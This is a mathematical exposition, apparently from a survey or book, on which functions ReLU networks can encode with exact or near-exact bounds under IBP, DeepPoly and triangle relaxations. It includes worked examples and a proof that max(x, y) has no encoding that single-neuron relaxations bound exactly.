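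Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, build each bump from 4m + 2 ReLUs instead of 10m − 3. For images of 784 pixels, that is 3,138 ReLUs instead of 7,837. For each coordinate, they subtract one step from another, which gives 1 inside the box's interval and 0 well outside it. They add the m results and apply one more step to test whether the sum is m. If an input box lies well outside the interval in even one coordinate, that coordinate contributes 0 and the others at most 1 each, so the sum is at most m − 1. The number of bumps remains exponential in the number of inputs.

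This version uses the activation function only to build steps, so it also works for other activations. Wang and colleagues call a function *squashable* if it is non-decreasing with two different finite limits at −∞ and ∞, or if a small network of copies of it has these properties. The sigmoid and tanh qualify directly. ReLU has no finite limit at ∞, but ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 up to x = −1 and 1 from x = 0 on. Compressing such a function horizontally makes it as steep as needed. The sigmoid never reaches its limits, so bumps built from it are slightly off even where they should be flat. Wang and colleagues make these errors small enough that the construction still works after the bumps are summed, and use levels of height e/3 to leave room for them.

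### Why a small error does not give exactness

The approximation theorem has the form "for every e there is a network such that, for every box, the error is at most e". Exactness would need one network that works for every e. In the example of |x|, a smaller e requires more levels, and no finite number of levels brings the error to 0.

Every piecewise linear function f has *encodings*, ReLU networks that equal f at every input, with IBP bounds as close to exact as one likes. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on letting n differ slightly from f. To construct such an encoding, let n be a network whose IBP bounds are within e of the true range of f. Some ReLU network computes the difference f − n, whose true values lie in [−e, e]. Clamping its output to [−e, e] changes no value on the domain, and adding n then gives a network that equals f at every input. Its IBP bounds are within 2e of the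 true range, because the clamped difference adds at most e on either side. For |x| and max(x, y), the worst error over all boxes can be arbitrarily small, but it can't be 0.

The four-level network shows how both results can hold. Its output is 1/2 at the inputs −1/2 and 1/2, so by the theorem of Mirman and colleagues, some box strictly between these inputs has 1/2 in its IBP output. One such box is [−3/8, 3/8], shown in the inexact row of the table. For a network with N levels, where N is even, [−1/2 + h/2, 1/2 − h/2] is such a box. It approaches [−1/2, 1/2] as N grows but stays strictly inside it.

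Hwang and colleagues get their exact bounds for floating-point networks in the same way, by adding up indicator functions of boxes level by level, but they use one level per floating-point number. Each indicator jumps between two neighbouring numbers, so no input lies partway up a step, and the error that remained in the example disappears. Single precision requires about a billion levels between 0 and 1 alone.

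The approximation theorem also holds for relaxations at least as tight as IBP, such as DeepPoly-0 and the triangle relaxation, because their bounds lie between IBP's and the true range. A tighter relaxation therefore can't increase the set of functions that networks can approximate and bound to within any given positive error, but it may allow smaller networks.

### When the remaining error matters

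A classifier's output only has to be on the correct side of the decision threshold, so a small error is harmless if the true output is far enough from the threshold. Wang and colleagues use this to show that a provably robust classifier exists whenever a robust one does. Suppose a continuous two-class classifier f is robust on a box around each of finitely many points and never equals the threshold on those boxes. Let d be its smallest distance from the threshold on the boxes. If a network's IBP bounds are within some e < d of the true range of f on every box, then both bounds are always on the correct side of the threshold.

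With more than two classes, IBP also can't verify that one score stays above another when both vary. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate a modified classifier in which every score except the winner's is 0. They assume that the scores never tie, which would force the same class everywhere on a connected domain. But the argument needs this assumption only on the boxes, since one can extend the modified scores continuously to the rest of the domain.

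The three-point dataset of Mirman and colleagues is consistent with this. It requires a proof for every radius below 1, and any classifier's distance from the threshold shrinks to 0 as the radius approaches 1, so no single e is small enough for all radii. A small enough e does suffice whenever there is a gap between the regions. For example, if IBP's bounds are within e of the true range of 1 − |x|, they prove robustness around 0 for every radius below 1 − e.

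### Finding such a network is hard

Both constructions assume that one can tell on which boxes f is above a given level. If f is a network, this is a verification problem, and Wang and colleagues prove that no other construction can avoid the difficulty. They consider the task of computing the minimum and maximum of a network from [0, 1]^m to [0, 1] over its whole domain, each to within e. This is NP-hard and coNP-hard for any fixed e < 1/2, but trivial for e ≥ 1/2, since one can always answer 1/2 for both.

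The proof of NP-hardness turns a logical formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input x, and its negation becomes 1 − x. An input such as 1/2 could make a variable partly true and partly false, so a steep step counts a value as true only above 0.6, which x and 1 − x can't both exceed. Further steps compute the ORs and the final AND. The network's maximum is above 1/2 + e if some assignment satisfies the formula, and at most 1/2 − e otherwise. Approximating the maximum to within e is therefore enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

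Wang and colleagues call the range problem "Δ₂-intermediate", meaning that it is at least as hard as NP and coNP and lies in Σ₂ ∩ Π₂, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Membership in Σ₂ ∩ Π₂ assumes that inputs have finite precision and the network runs in polynomial time. Δ₂ more often denotes the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle. The range problem is in that class too, because the algorithm can narrow down the maximum by bisection, using the oracle to check whether any input gives an output above a given number, and can do likewise for the minimum.

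Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can turn every network into another whose IBP bounds are within e < 1/2 of the original's true range. With such an algorithm, one fast IBP pass over [0, 1]^m on the new network would solve the range problem. Starting from a network that is already accurate and robust does not help in the worst case.

Even if we ignore the difficulty of finding the network, some functions that small networks compute probably have accurate interval bounds only on enormous networks. Let F be a network of polynomial size that takes a Boolean formula and an assignment as input and checks whether the assignment satisfies the formula. Suppose another network of polynomial size, counting the digits of its weights, had IBP bounds within e < 1/2 for F on every box. We could then decide whether a formula is satisfiable in one pass, by fixing the formula and letting the assignment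 range over its whole cube. One network for each formula length would solve an NP-complete problem, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Most complexity theorists consider this very unlikely.

### Networks of practical size

Baader and colleagues conclude from their theorem that if a trained network is satisfactory, some other network is as accurate and can be certified with IBP as well as the first can with an exact verifier. If training fails to find it, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. This is correct for finitely many boxes, but the network could be too small by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mirman and colleagues wrote that such theorems "even contradict" the accuracy gap observed in certified training. The two conflict only if networks of the size people train can also have such accurate bounds, which the theorems don't establish.

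Certifying only the training data takes a much smaller network. If the boxes around images of different classes don't touch, one bump per image is enough, with each bump feeding the score of its image's class. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, bumps of the kind Wang and colleagues use need about 188 million ReLUs, and IBP then proves robustness on every training box. The network is useless on new images, because all scores are 0 outside the bumps. It is still not known whether a network of practical size can both generalise to new images and have tight interval bounds around them. The hardness results don't settle this, because they use functions that encode logical formulas, and nobody has shown that recognising images is similarly hard.

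## DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation on functions of one variable

IBP has no exact encoding of |x| because it does not track how ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) depend on each other. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation bound each neuron by lines in x, and when we add these lines, the x terms can cancel. This makes exact bounds possible for |x| and every convex function of one variable, and, with a few more layers, for every piecewise linear function of one variable.

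### Two encodings of the absolute value

DeepPoly-0 is exact on every box for the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|. On [−1, 1], the chords above ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. The lower lines of DeepPoly-0 are both 0, so the bounds are [0, 1], which is exact. On any other interval [l, u] with 0 in its interior, the two chords add up to the straight line between the end points of the graph of |x|, and the maximum of that line is the larger of −l and u. On intervals that don't contain 0 in their interior, both neurons are stable, so the bounds are exact there too.

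The function has a smaller encoding, −x + 2 ReLU(x), with −x on a skip connection. The upper bound is still fine, since −x + 2·(x + 1)/2 = 1. But the lower line of DeepPoly-0 is now −x + 2·0 = −x, which falls to −1 at x = 1. The triangle relaxation can use both lower lines of the ReLU together, and gets

−x + 2 max(0, x) = |x|,

whose minimum is 0. On [−1, 1], the bounds are:

| Encoding of \|x\| | IBP | DeepPoly-0 | DeepPoly-1 | Triangle |
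|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| −x + 2 ReLU(x) | [−1, 3] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |

DeepPoly-1 also fails on the smaller network, because its lower line is −x + 2x = x. But any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line for an unstable ReLU, and a slope of 1/2 would give −x + 2·(x/2) = 0, which is exact. The loss in the second row comes from fixing the slope at 0 or 1, so a verifier that optimises the slope for each neuron can avoid it.

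### One-layer encodings of convex functions

Let f be a convex piecewise linear function on [x₀, xₙ] that changes slope at x₁, …, xₙ₋₁. Call these points its kinks, and let a₀ < a₁ < … < aₙ₋₁ be the slopes of its n pieces. At the kink xᵢ the slope rises by gᵢ = aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ > 0. Baader and colleagues write f with one hidden layer as

f(x) = b + cx + Σ gᵢ ReLU(±(x − xᵢ)),

where the sign at each kink is a free choice. A neuron with a plus sign switches on to the right of its kink and one with a minus sign to the left, but either way the slope rises by gᵢ at xᵢ. Since ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) = v, flipping a sign changes the sum only by an affine function, which b and c can absorb. With n − 1 kinks there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such encodings.

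Both DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation give an exact upper bound in all these cases. Every gᵢ is positive, so the bound uses the neurons' chords. Each chord agrees with its ReLU at both ends of the box, so the whole sum is the line that joins the end points of the graph of f. Since f is convex, both f and the line are largest at an end of the box, where they agree, so their maxima are equal.

The lower bound of DeepPoly-0 depends on the signs. Consider a small box around xᵢ that contains no other kink. Only the neuron at xᵢ is unstable, and DeepPoly-0 replaces it with 0. What remains is a line through the kink that continues the piece of f on which this neuron is off. This is the left piece, with slope aᵢ₋₁, if the neuron opens to the right, and the right piece, with slope aᵢ, if it opens to the left. The lowest point of this line has to match the minimum of f on the box:

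- If neither slope is negative, f is smallest at the left end of the box. The line must follow the left piece, so the neuron must open to the right.
- If neither slope is positive, f is smallest at the right end, and the neuron must open to the left.
- If the slope changes from negative to positive, f is smallest at the kink itself. The line must be flat, and neither sign makes it flat.

In the last case, we can split the kink between two neurons, aᵢ ReLU(x − xᵢ) + |aᵢ₋₁| ReLU(xᵢ − x), and let no other term contribute slope there. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) does this for |x|.

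Every neuron therefore has to open away from the minimum of f. This condition is also sufficient. If a box contains a minimum of f, every neuron that is not constantly 0 on the box is unstable or has its kink at an end of the box, and the lower line is the constant b = min f. If the box lies to the right of the minimum, the lower line extends the piece of f at the left end of the box. This line doesn't fall, so its minimum is f(l), which is also the minimum of f on the box. The same argument works for boxes to the left of the minimum.

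Baader and colleagues state the result for networks of the form b + Σ gᵢ ReLU(±(x − xᵢ)), with positive weights and no linear term. Exactly one such network encodes f with exact DeepPoly-0 bounds. It has n − 1 neurons if f has a flat piece and n otherwise. The extra neuron is either a second one at the minimum or, if f is monotone, an always-active neuron at the end of the domain that gives the lowest piece its slope. The network is unique only among networks of this form. The step construction for monotone functions, which has two hidden layers, is also exact under DeepPoly-0 because DeepPoly-0 is at least as tight as IBP.

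### Adding convex hulls

The triangle relaxation is exact for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ choices of signs. The proof by Baader and colleagues relies on a lemma about convex functions p and q of one variable. On an interval, the convex hull of the graph of p is the region between p and its chord, and likewise for q. Adding the two regions at each x gives the region between p + q and the sum of the chords. The sum of the chords is the chord of p + q, so this region is the convex hull of the graph of p + q.

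For a single ReLU of an affine function of x, the triangle is the convex hull of the graph. The graph of an affine term is its own convex hull, and multiplying a term by a positive weight only stretches its hull. The relaxation of the whole one-layer network is therefore the convex hull of the graph of f, and its lowest and highest points give the true minimum and maximum of f.

The lemma requires the terms to be all convex or, with the signs reversed, all concave. The triangle bounds for the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) are loose because ReLU(x) is convex and −ReLU(x) is concave.

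For an example with more than one kink, let f have slopes −2, −1, 1 and 2 on [−2, 2], with kinks at −1, 0 and 1 and f(0) = 0. Its range is [0, 3]. The three kinks give eight encodings, one of which is

−1 + ReLU(x + 1) + 2 ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1).

On [−2, 2] all three neurons are unstable, so the DeepPoly-0 lower bound is the minimum of b + cx. Over the eight encodings it takes the values −5, −4, −2 and −1, each of them twice. The encoding above gives −1. Its lower line is flat but too low, because the neuron at −1 opens towards the minimum. The triangle relaxation gives [0, 3] for all eight. DeepPoly-0 needs a fourth neuron:

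ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

Baader and colleagues describe the difference as an exponentially larger solution space for the triangle relaxation. With 20 kinks there are 1,048,576 sign choices. The difference is even larger than this count, because one can also split any kink into β ReLU(x − xᵢ) + (gᵢ − β) ReLU(xᵢ − x), for any β between 0 and gᵢ, and the triangle relaxation stays exact. The exact encodings therefore fill an (n − 1)-dimensional box whose corners are the 2ⁿ⁻¹ sign choices, and DeepPoly-0 is exact at only one point of this box.

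Having more encodings of the same function does not by itself mean that more functions are expressible. Baader and colleagues hypothesise that training with a tighter relaxation enlarges the effective hypothesis space of a given architecture. The one-layer case modestly supports this. With a linear term and n − 1 neurons, the triangle relaxation can express every convex function with n − 1 kinks, while DeepPoly-0 can express only those that are monotone or have a flat piece. With one more neuron, DeepPoly-0 can express the rest too.

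### DeepPoly-1

DeepPoly-1 is not exact even for the network ReLU(x). On [−1, 1] its lower line is x, which gives a lower bound of −1. The network x + ReLU(−x) computes the same function, and here the lower line is x + (−x) = 0. The upper line is

x + (1 − x)/2 = (x + 1)/2,

which is the usual chord. Under DeepPoly-1, then, x + ReLU(−x) has the same two lines as ReLU(x) has under DeepPoly-0, and this holds on every interval. The reverse is also true.

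Replacing ReLU(v) by v + ReLU(−v) at every neuron, with v on a skip connection, turns a network with exact DeepPoly-0 bounds into one with exact DeepPoly-1 bounds. The bounding lines stay the same at each step of the back-substitution, and so do the final bounds. Baader and colleagues conclude that the two variants can express the same functions.

The replacement also matters for monotone functions. DeepPoly-1 is not always tighter than IBP, so the step construction for IBP doesn't automatically work for DeepPoly-1. For the step 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) on [−1, 2], IBP gives the exact range [0, 1], while DeepPoly-1 gives [−1, 2] before the replacement and [0, 1] after it. The replacement changes nothing for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) because the added terms x and −x cancel, so both variants are exact for that network.

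### The tent function

A function that is neither convex nor monotone needs neurons with weights of both signs in one layer, and then the hulls no longer add up to a hull. The simplest example is the tent that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. On [−2, 2] it equals

ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

The three chords on this box are 3(x + 2)/4, (x + 2)/2 and (x + 2)/4. For the upper bound, the triangle relaxation takes the chords of the two neurons with positive weights and the lower lines of the other:

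3(x + 2)/4 + (x + 2)/4 − 2 max(0, x) = x + 2 − 2 max(0, x).

This reaches 2 at x = 0. For the lower bound it takes the opposite choices,

max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1) − (x + 2),

which is −1 for every x between −1 and 1. The bounds are [−1, 2], three times as wide as the true range [0, 1].

No other network with one hidden layer does better on this box. In any such network, the neurons with positive weights form a convex part and those with negative weights form a concave part. The upper bound exceeds the function at each x by the distance between the convex part and its chord. The convex part must contain the kinks at −1 and 1, which alone put the chord 1 above the convex part at x = 0. Further neurons can only widen this gap. The same argument with the concave part gives a lower bound of at most −1.

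A second layer solves the problem. The network

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

also computes the tent. On [−2, 2] the two inner chords add up to 2, so the outer ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1] and the output in [0, 1]. The bounds are exact on every other box too. The expression inside the outer ReLU is 1 − |x|, for which both DeepPoly-0 and the triangle relaxation are exact, and a ReLU turns exact bounds on its input into exact bounds on its output. IBP is exact on [−2, 2] as well, thanks to the outer ReLU, but on [−1/2, 1/2] it gives [0, 1] instead of [1/2, 1].

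### Every function of one variable

The tent shows that convexity and monotonicity are not necessary for exactness under a single-neuron relaxation. Baader and colleagues leave open whether all piecewise linear functions of one variable can be expressed exactly in this way, and their published table has a question mark for DeepPoly-0, DeepPoly-1 and the triangle relaxation. The question concerns only exactness, because IBP bounds within any positive error are always possible. The abstract of Baader's doctoral thesis, *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), doesn't announce an answer. It says only that tighter relaxations allow a broader class of functions or more freedom in encoding the same one. Mao and colleagues nevertheless cite Baader and colleagues for the claim that single-neuron relaxations can express piecewise linear functions of one variable in general, but the cited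 paper proves this only for monotone, convex and concave functions.

The general statement still holds. The proof combines the tent with the idea of cutting a function into levels, which gave approximate IBP bounds for |x|, but here the cuts go exactly where f has its kinks.

1. List the values of f at its kinks and at the ends of its domain, in increasing order: y₀ < y₁ < … < yₘ. Let the slice sₖ be the part of f between yₖ and yₖ₊₁. It is 0 where f is below the slice, f − yₖ inside it, and h = yₖ₊₁ − yₖ above it. Then f = y₀ + s₀ + … + sₘ₋₁.

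2. No kink has a value strictly inside a slice, so f always crosses a slice in a straight line and never turns back halfway. The graph of a slice is therefore a row of separate bumps. Each bump rises in a straight line from 0 to h, stays at h on a plateau [p, q], which may be a single point, and falls in a straight line back to 0. (At the ends of the domain, a bump may lack one of its sides.)

3. If the sides have slopes r and −d, the network for a bump is t(x) = ReLU(h − r ReLU(p − x) − d ReLU(x − q)). The slice is h − ReLU(h − t₁ − t₂ − …), with one t for each bump. The bumps don't overlap, so their sum never exceeds h, and this last clamp changes no value.

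The DeepPoly-0 upper bound for one slice is exact on every box. If the box contains a point of a plateau, the true maximum is h, and the clamp keeps the upper bound from exceeding h. Otherwise the box lies between two neighbouring plateaus or beyond the outermost one. All the inner ReLUs are then stable on the box, and at most two bumps are not constantly 0, one falling and the next rising. Each of these is a ReLU of an affine function, so their sum is convex, and the chord of the sum is the sum of their chords.

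For the lower bound, suppose the slice is 0 somewhere on the box. No bump has a lower bound below 0, so the slice's lower bound is 0, as required. If the slice is positive on the whole box, the box lies inside a single bump, and all the others are stably 0. The expression inside this bump's outer ReLU is a concave function computed with one hidden layer, whose neurons open away from the function's maximum. DeepPoly-0 is exact for this function, and the function's minimum is positive, so the outer ReLU is stable and leaves the bound unchanged.

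Each slice is a non-decreasing function of f, so on any box all the slices reach their maxima at the same input, where f is largest, and their minima where f is smallest. Adding the slices' exact bounds therefore gives exact bounds on their sum, as with the steps of a monotone function. The triangle relaxation is at least as tight as DeepPoly-0, so it is exact for the same network. Replacing each ReLU(v) by v + ReLU(−v) gives a network for which DeepPoly-1 is exact. The construction uses three hidden layers, and the number of ReLUs grows at most quadratically with the number of pieces.

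As an example, let f(0) = 0, f(1) = 2, f(2) = 1 and f(3) = 2, with straight lines in between. The cuts are at 0, 1 and 2. The lower slice has one bump, which rises between 0 and 1/2 and then stays at 1, so its network is ReLU(1 − 2 ReLU(1/2 − x)). The upper slice has two:

- t₁ = ReLU(1 − 2 ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(x − 1)), with its peak at 1;
- t₂ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(3 − x)), which rises from 2 to 3.

With the clamp 1 − ReLU(1 − t₁ − t₂), the network has eight ReLUs. On the box [3/2, 11/4], the lower slice is 1, the first bump falls from 1/2 to 0, and the second rises from 0 to 3/4. The bumps' chords add up to a line from 1/2 to 3/4, so DeepPoly-0 bounds f by its true range, [1, 7/4]. IBP adds the bumps' highest values to get 5/4, which the clamp reduces to 1, giving [1, 2]. The same error remained for IBP with the levels of |x|.

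On [3/4, 11/4], which contains the peak at 1, the DeepPoly-0 upper bounds for the bumps also add up to more than 1. The clamp is necessary here, and with it DeepPoly-0 gives the exact bounds [1, 2].

The table shows which functions of one variable have at least one encoding with exact bounds. The entries for all piecewise linear functions under DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation come from the slices. The last row allows joint constraints on a whole layer, and with these one hidden layer is enough.

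| Relaxation | Monotone | Convex | All piecewise linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly-0 | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepPoly-1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Triangle | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-neuron, whole layer | yes | yes | yes |

IBP differs from the tighter relaxations in which functions of one variable it can express. The tighter relaxations can all express the same functions, but they differ in how many encodings are exact and how large or deep these encodings must be.

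## The maximum of two numbers: why every single-neuron relaxation fails

Every piecewise linear function of one variable can be encoded as a ReLU network with exact DeepPoly and triangle bounds. This does not extend to two variables, even for a function as simple as max(x, y). Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes it with exact triangle bounds on every box.

### The unit square

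On [0, 1] × [0, 1], max(x, y) ranges over [0, 1]. The usual network for it is y + ReLU(x − y), with y on a skip connection. The neuron's input x − y lies in [−1, 1], so its chord is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives the upper bound

max(x, y) ≤ (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 3/2 at (1, 1). The two lower lines of the triangle give y and x, and the larger of these is the function itself, so the lower bound of 0 is exact. DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1 use the same chord and one lower line each, and they also return [0, 3/2]. IBP adds [0, 1] and [0, 1] to get [0, 2].

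The extra 1/2 arises because the neuron's input, x − y, doesn't determine x and y. At (x, y) = (1, 1), this input is 0 and the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output up to 1/2, because (0, 1/2) is the midpoint of the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) on the ReLU's graph. In the unit square, x − y is −1 only at the corner (0, 1) and 1 only at the corner (1, 0). Halfway between these corners, at the centre of the square, an output of 1/2 would make y + 1/2 equal to 1, which doesn't exceed the true maximum over the square. But x − y is also 0 at (1, 1), and a relaxation that depends only on this difference must allow the same outputs at both points. With a single input x, a neuron in the first layer doesn't have this problem, because its input is an affine function of x and determines x unless it is constant.

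Another encoding treats the two inputs alike:

(x + y)/2 + ReLU(x − y)/2 + ReLU(y − x)/2.

The last two terms add up to |x − y|/2, and the triangle relaxation is still exact for the absolute value in this form. The chords add up to 1, which gives the correct bound |x − y|/2 ≤ 1/2. |x − y| is largest at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (x + y)/2 is largest at (1, 1). The relaxation adds the two maxima anyway, so its upper bound is again (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2. IBP again gives [0, 2].

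A common mixed-integer formulation for exact solvers gives each ReLU a binary variable for its state. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that when this variable can take any value between 0 and 1, the formulation is exactly the triangle relaxation. A solver that starts from this relaxation therefore also starts with a bound of 3/2, and must branch or add constraints to reach 1.

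### Smaller boxes

On a square with side s whose diagonal lies on the line x = y, the chord is (x − y + s)/2, and the upper bound is too high by s/2. Shrinking the square reduces the error only in proportion to s, so the error is always half the width of the true range.

More generally, take a box [a, b] × [c, d] with positive side lengths and b ≥ d. If a < d, the neuron is unstable, and the same calculation gives an error of

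(d − c)(d − a) / ((b − a) + (d − c)).

On every box whose interior meets the line x = y, the triangle relaxation of y + ReLU(x − y) gives an upper bound strictly greater than the true maximum. For example, on [0, 1] × [0, 1/2] the bound is 7/6 instead of 1.

A verifier that splits only the input box cannot reach the exact bound of 1 with finitely many cuts. However it divides the unit square into smaller boxes, one of them has its top corner at (1, 1), and the line x = y runs through that box's interior. Halving both sides six times reduces the bound from 3/2 to 1 + 1/128. Splitting on the neuron instead gives the exact bound, because the network computes x where x ≥ y and y where x ≤ y, and a linear program finds the exact maximum on each part. With more inputs, however, the number of subproblems can grow exponentially. For the maximum of d numbers, computed as a chain of pairwise maxima,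 Mao and colleagues count 2^(d−1) subproblems for a search that splits neurons until all of them are stable.

### Zooming in on the diagonal

Other encodings of max(x, y) can be much larger and deeper, and a clamp shows that extra neurons can remove the error on the unit square. The proof has to rule out all of them. For any given encoding, Baader and colleagues take a square so small that the encoding becomes simple inside it. They then reduce the network to y + ReLU(x − y) without loosening its bounds. If this reduced network has inexact bounds on the small square, so does the original.

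Let h be a finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y). Its neurons divide the plane into finitely many regions on which h is affine, and the borders between the regions lie on finitely many lines. One of these lines is the diagonal x = y, because max(x, y) has its kink there. Every other line meets the diagonal in at most one point, so all but finitely many points of the diagonal lie on no other line. Let p be one of these points. Near p, a neuron can change its state only across the diagonal.

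Now let v be the input of some neuron, as a function of x and y. There are two cases:

- If v is not 0 at p, the neuron is always on or always off near p. The relaxation also recognises this on a small enough square around p. Even IBP is exact when the box is a single point, and its bounds change continuously with the box.
- If v is 0 at p, it is 0 all along the diagonal near p. Otherwise v would change sign as we move along the diagonal through p, and the neuron would switch there on some other line. So v depends only on z = x − y and has the form γz + α ReLU(z).

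Since there are finitely many neurons, one square around p is small enough for all of them. Let s be its side length.

Both steps require the network to have finitely many neurons. With infinitely many, the other lines could cross the diagonal at a dense set of points, so no point on it would have a neighbourhood free of them. The squares that suit each neuron could also become arbitrarily small.

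Baader and colleagues argue by continuity that every neuron keeps its type under the relaxation. This is correct in the first case but can fail in the second. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(z), and a third receives their difference. The third neuron's input is always 0, but the triangle relaxation bounds it by [−s/2, s/2] on every square of side s centred on the diagonal, so the relaxation treats the neuron as unstable however small the square is. The proof still holds because the input of such a neuron depends only on z, and the next step can handle all neurons of this kind.

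### Reducing the network to one neuron

On the small square, a neuron that is always off contributes nothing, and one that is always on passes its input to the next affine map. Removing both kinds leaves a network that we can write recursively as

hᵢ = Lᵢ₋₁ + Wᵢ ReLU(Rᵢ₋₁).

Here L and R are networks of the same form with one layer fewer, and h₀ is an affine function of x and y. L collects everything that reaches the output without passing through the last layer of ReLUs. The input to every remaining ReLU depends only on z.

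Two lemmas then shorten this network from the inside out. The first merges a sum of ReLUs that all switch at z = 0:

Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢz) = γz + α ReLU(z).

To the left of 0, only the terms with negative wᵢ are active, so γ is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over these terms. To the right, only the terms with positive wᵢ are active, so the sum of their aᵢwᵢ must be α + γ. For example, 2 ReLU(z) − ReLU(3z) + ReLU(−z) has γ = −1 and α = 0, so it equals −z. On [−1, 1], the triangle relaxation bounds the original sum by [−3/2, 3/2] and the replacement, −z, by its true range, [−1, 1].

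The second lemma removes a ReLU around such an expression:

ReLU(γz + α ReLU(z)) = γ′z + α′ ReLU(z), with γ′ = −ReLU(−γ) and α′ = ReLU(α + γ) − γ′.

To the left of 0, the inner function is γz, which is positive only if γ is negative, so the outer ReLU keeps the slope γ if γ < 0 and otherwise makes it 0. To the right, it keeps the slope α + γ if this is positive and otherwise makes it 0. The result still has its only kink at z = 0, so the lemma applies again if another layer follows.

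Neither replacement can loosen the bounds. Each right-hand side contains a single ReLU, applied to z itself, so its triangle relaxation is the convex hull of the function's graph over the interval of z. The relaxation of the corresponding left-hand side is also convex and contains this graph, so it contains the hull.

After the last layer, what remains is

h′(x, y) = b + w₁x + w₂y + α ReLU(x − y).

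This network must still equal max(x, y) on the square. Where x < y, the ReLU is 0 and the function is y, so b = 0, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Where x > y, the function is x, so α = 1. The simplified network is therefore y + ReLU(x − y), and its upper bound on this square is too high by s/2. The bounds of h are no tighter, which contradicts the assumption that some encoding is exact on every box.

### Neurons that share inputs

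Baader and colleagues replace one part of the network at a time. However, L and R may share neurons, and the linear program of the triangle relaxation keeps track of this, so two loose bounds on separate parts might be impossible to reach together. We can check that the bounds are still loose by assigning values to all neurons at once.

On the small square, every quantity in the network is an affine function of x and y plus some multiple of ReLU(z). Replace ReLU(z) by its chord (z + s)/2 in all of them. The resulting values satisfy every constraint of the relaxation, at every point of the square:

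1. The affine maps still hold, because the replacement is linear.
2. A neuron that is always on has the same expression as its input, and one that is always off has the expression 0. Both remain true after the replacement.
3. For any other neuron, both the input and the output depend only on z, and the replacement turns each into the straight line between its values at z = −s and z = s. The pair of input and output therefore lies on a segment between two points of the ReLU's graph. The triangle is convex and contains both points, so it contains the segment.

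The relaxation therefore allows the output y + (z + s)/2 = (x + y + s)/2 for every encoding. At the top corner of the square, this output exceeds the true maximum by s/2.

This also shows that no encoding has a smaller error than y + ReLU(x − y) on the small square. But s depends on the encoding, and a larger network can require a smaller s. If the error stays below e on all boxes, then every square of side 2e centred on the diagonal must contain an unstable neuron whose input is not 0 all along the diagonal. Encodings with smaller errors therefore need such neurons more densely along the line x = y.

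### Convex and monotone functions of several variables

Since max(x, y) is convex and non-decreasing in both arguments, no single-neuron relaxation can express all convex, monotone piecewise linear functions of two variables. The same holds for any larger number of variables, because a function of more variables can depend on only two of them.

Baader and colleagues find this surprising because the range of a monotone function on a box is trivial to compute. If f is non-decreasing in every input, its minimum is at the corner where all inputs are lowest and its maximum is at the corner where all are highest. For the maximum of two numbers on the unit square, these values are max(0, 0) = 0 and max(1, 1) = 1. Two evaluations of the network therefore give the exact range, while the triangle relaxation requires solving linear programs and gives an upper bound of 3/2.

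We can use the two evaluations because we know that the whole function is monotone. A relaxation works through the network neuron by neuron, and the neurons need not be monotone in the same direction. In y + ReLU(x − y), raising y raises the first term and lowers the second. No encoding of max(x, y) can avoid such opposing effects. If all weights of a ReLU network are non-negative, every neuron reaches its highest value at the top corner of the box and its lowest at the bottom corner, so even IBP is exact. Since no encoding of max(x, y) has exact IBP bounds, every encoding must have a negative weight.

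Some functions of several variables have exact encodings under single-neuron relaxations, so Mao and colleagues' claim that exactly bounded networks are limited to functions of one variable is too strong. The single neuron ReLU(x − y) has exact bounds on every box. More generally, any piecewise linear function of one affine combination of the inputs has an exact encoding, since the combination's range on a box is easy to compute exactly. The natural encoding of |x| + |y| also has exact bounds, because x and y vary independently.

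The chord argument helps to tell such functions from max(x, y). Suppose f has a convex kink, with slopes a₁, …, aₙ in the n inputs on one side and b₁, …, bₙ on the other. Choose a point p on the kink as before, and take a small cube that extends by r from p in each direction. The true maximum of f on the cube is

f(p) + r · max(Σ|aᵢ|, Σ|bᵢ|).

Replacing the ReLU by its chord shows that the triangle bound of any encoding is at least

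f(p) + r · Σ max(|aᵢ|, |bᵢ|).

The true rise and the bound agree only if one side of the kink is at least as steep as the other in every input. This excludes any function that switches between depending on one input and depending on another. For max(x, y), the slopes are (0, 1) and (1, 0), which gives a true rise of r and a bound of at least 2r. The function max(x, y/10) fails too, though by less, with r against 1.1r. For ReLU(x − y), the slopes are (0, 0) and (1, −1), and both the true rise and the bound are 2r. The condition is not sufficient, because boxes that are not centred on the kink can cause further errors.

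### The limits of the theorem

The theorem concerns exactness on every box. It does not apply to a single box chosen in advance, where a clamp is enough for exactness. It also gives no lower bound on the error, which some encodings make arbitrarily small even under IBP.

The failure is not peculiar to boxes. Baader and colleagues also consider inputs within a distance of 1/2 from the point (1/2, 1/2), measured in the ℓₚ norm. The true maximum of max(x, y) is 1 for every p ≥ 1. For p > 1, the triangle bound for y + ReLU(x − y) is

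(1 + 2^(1−1/p))/2.

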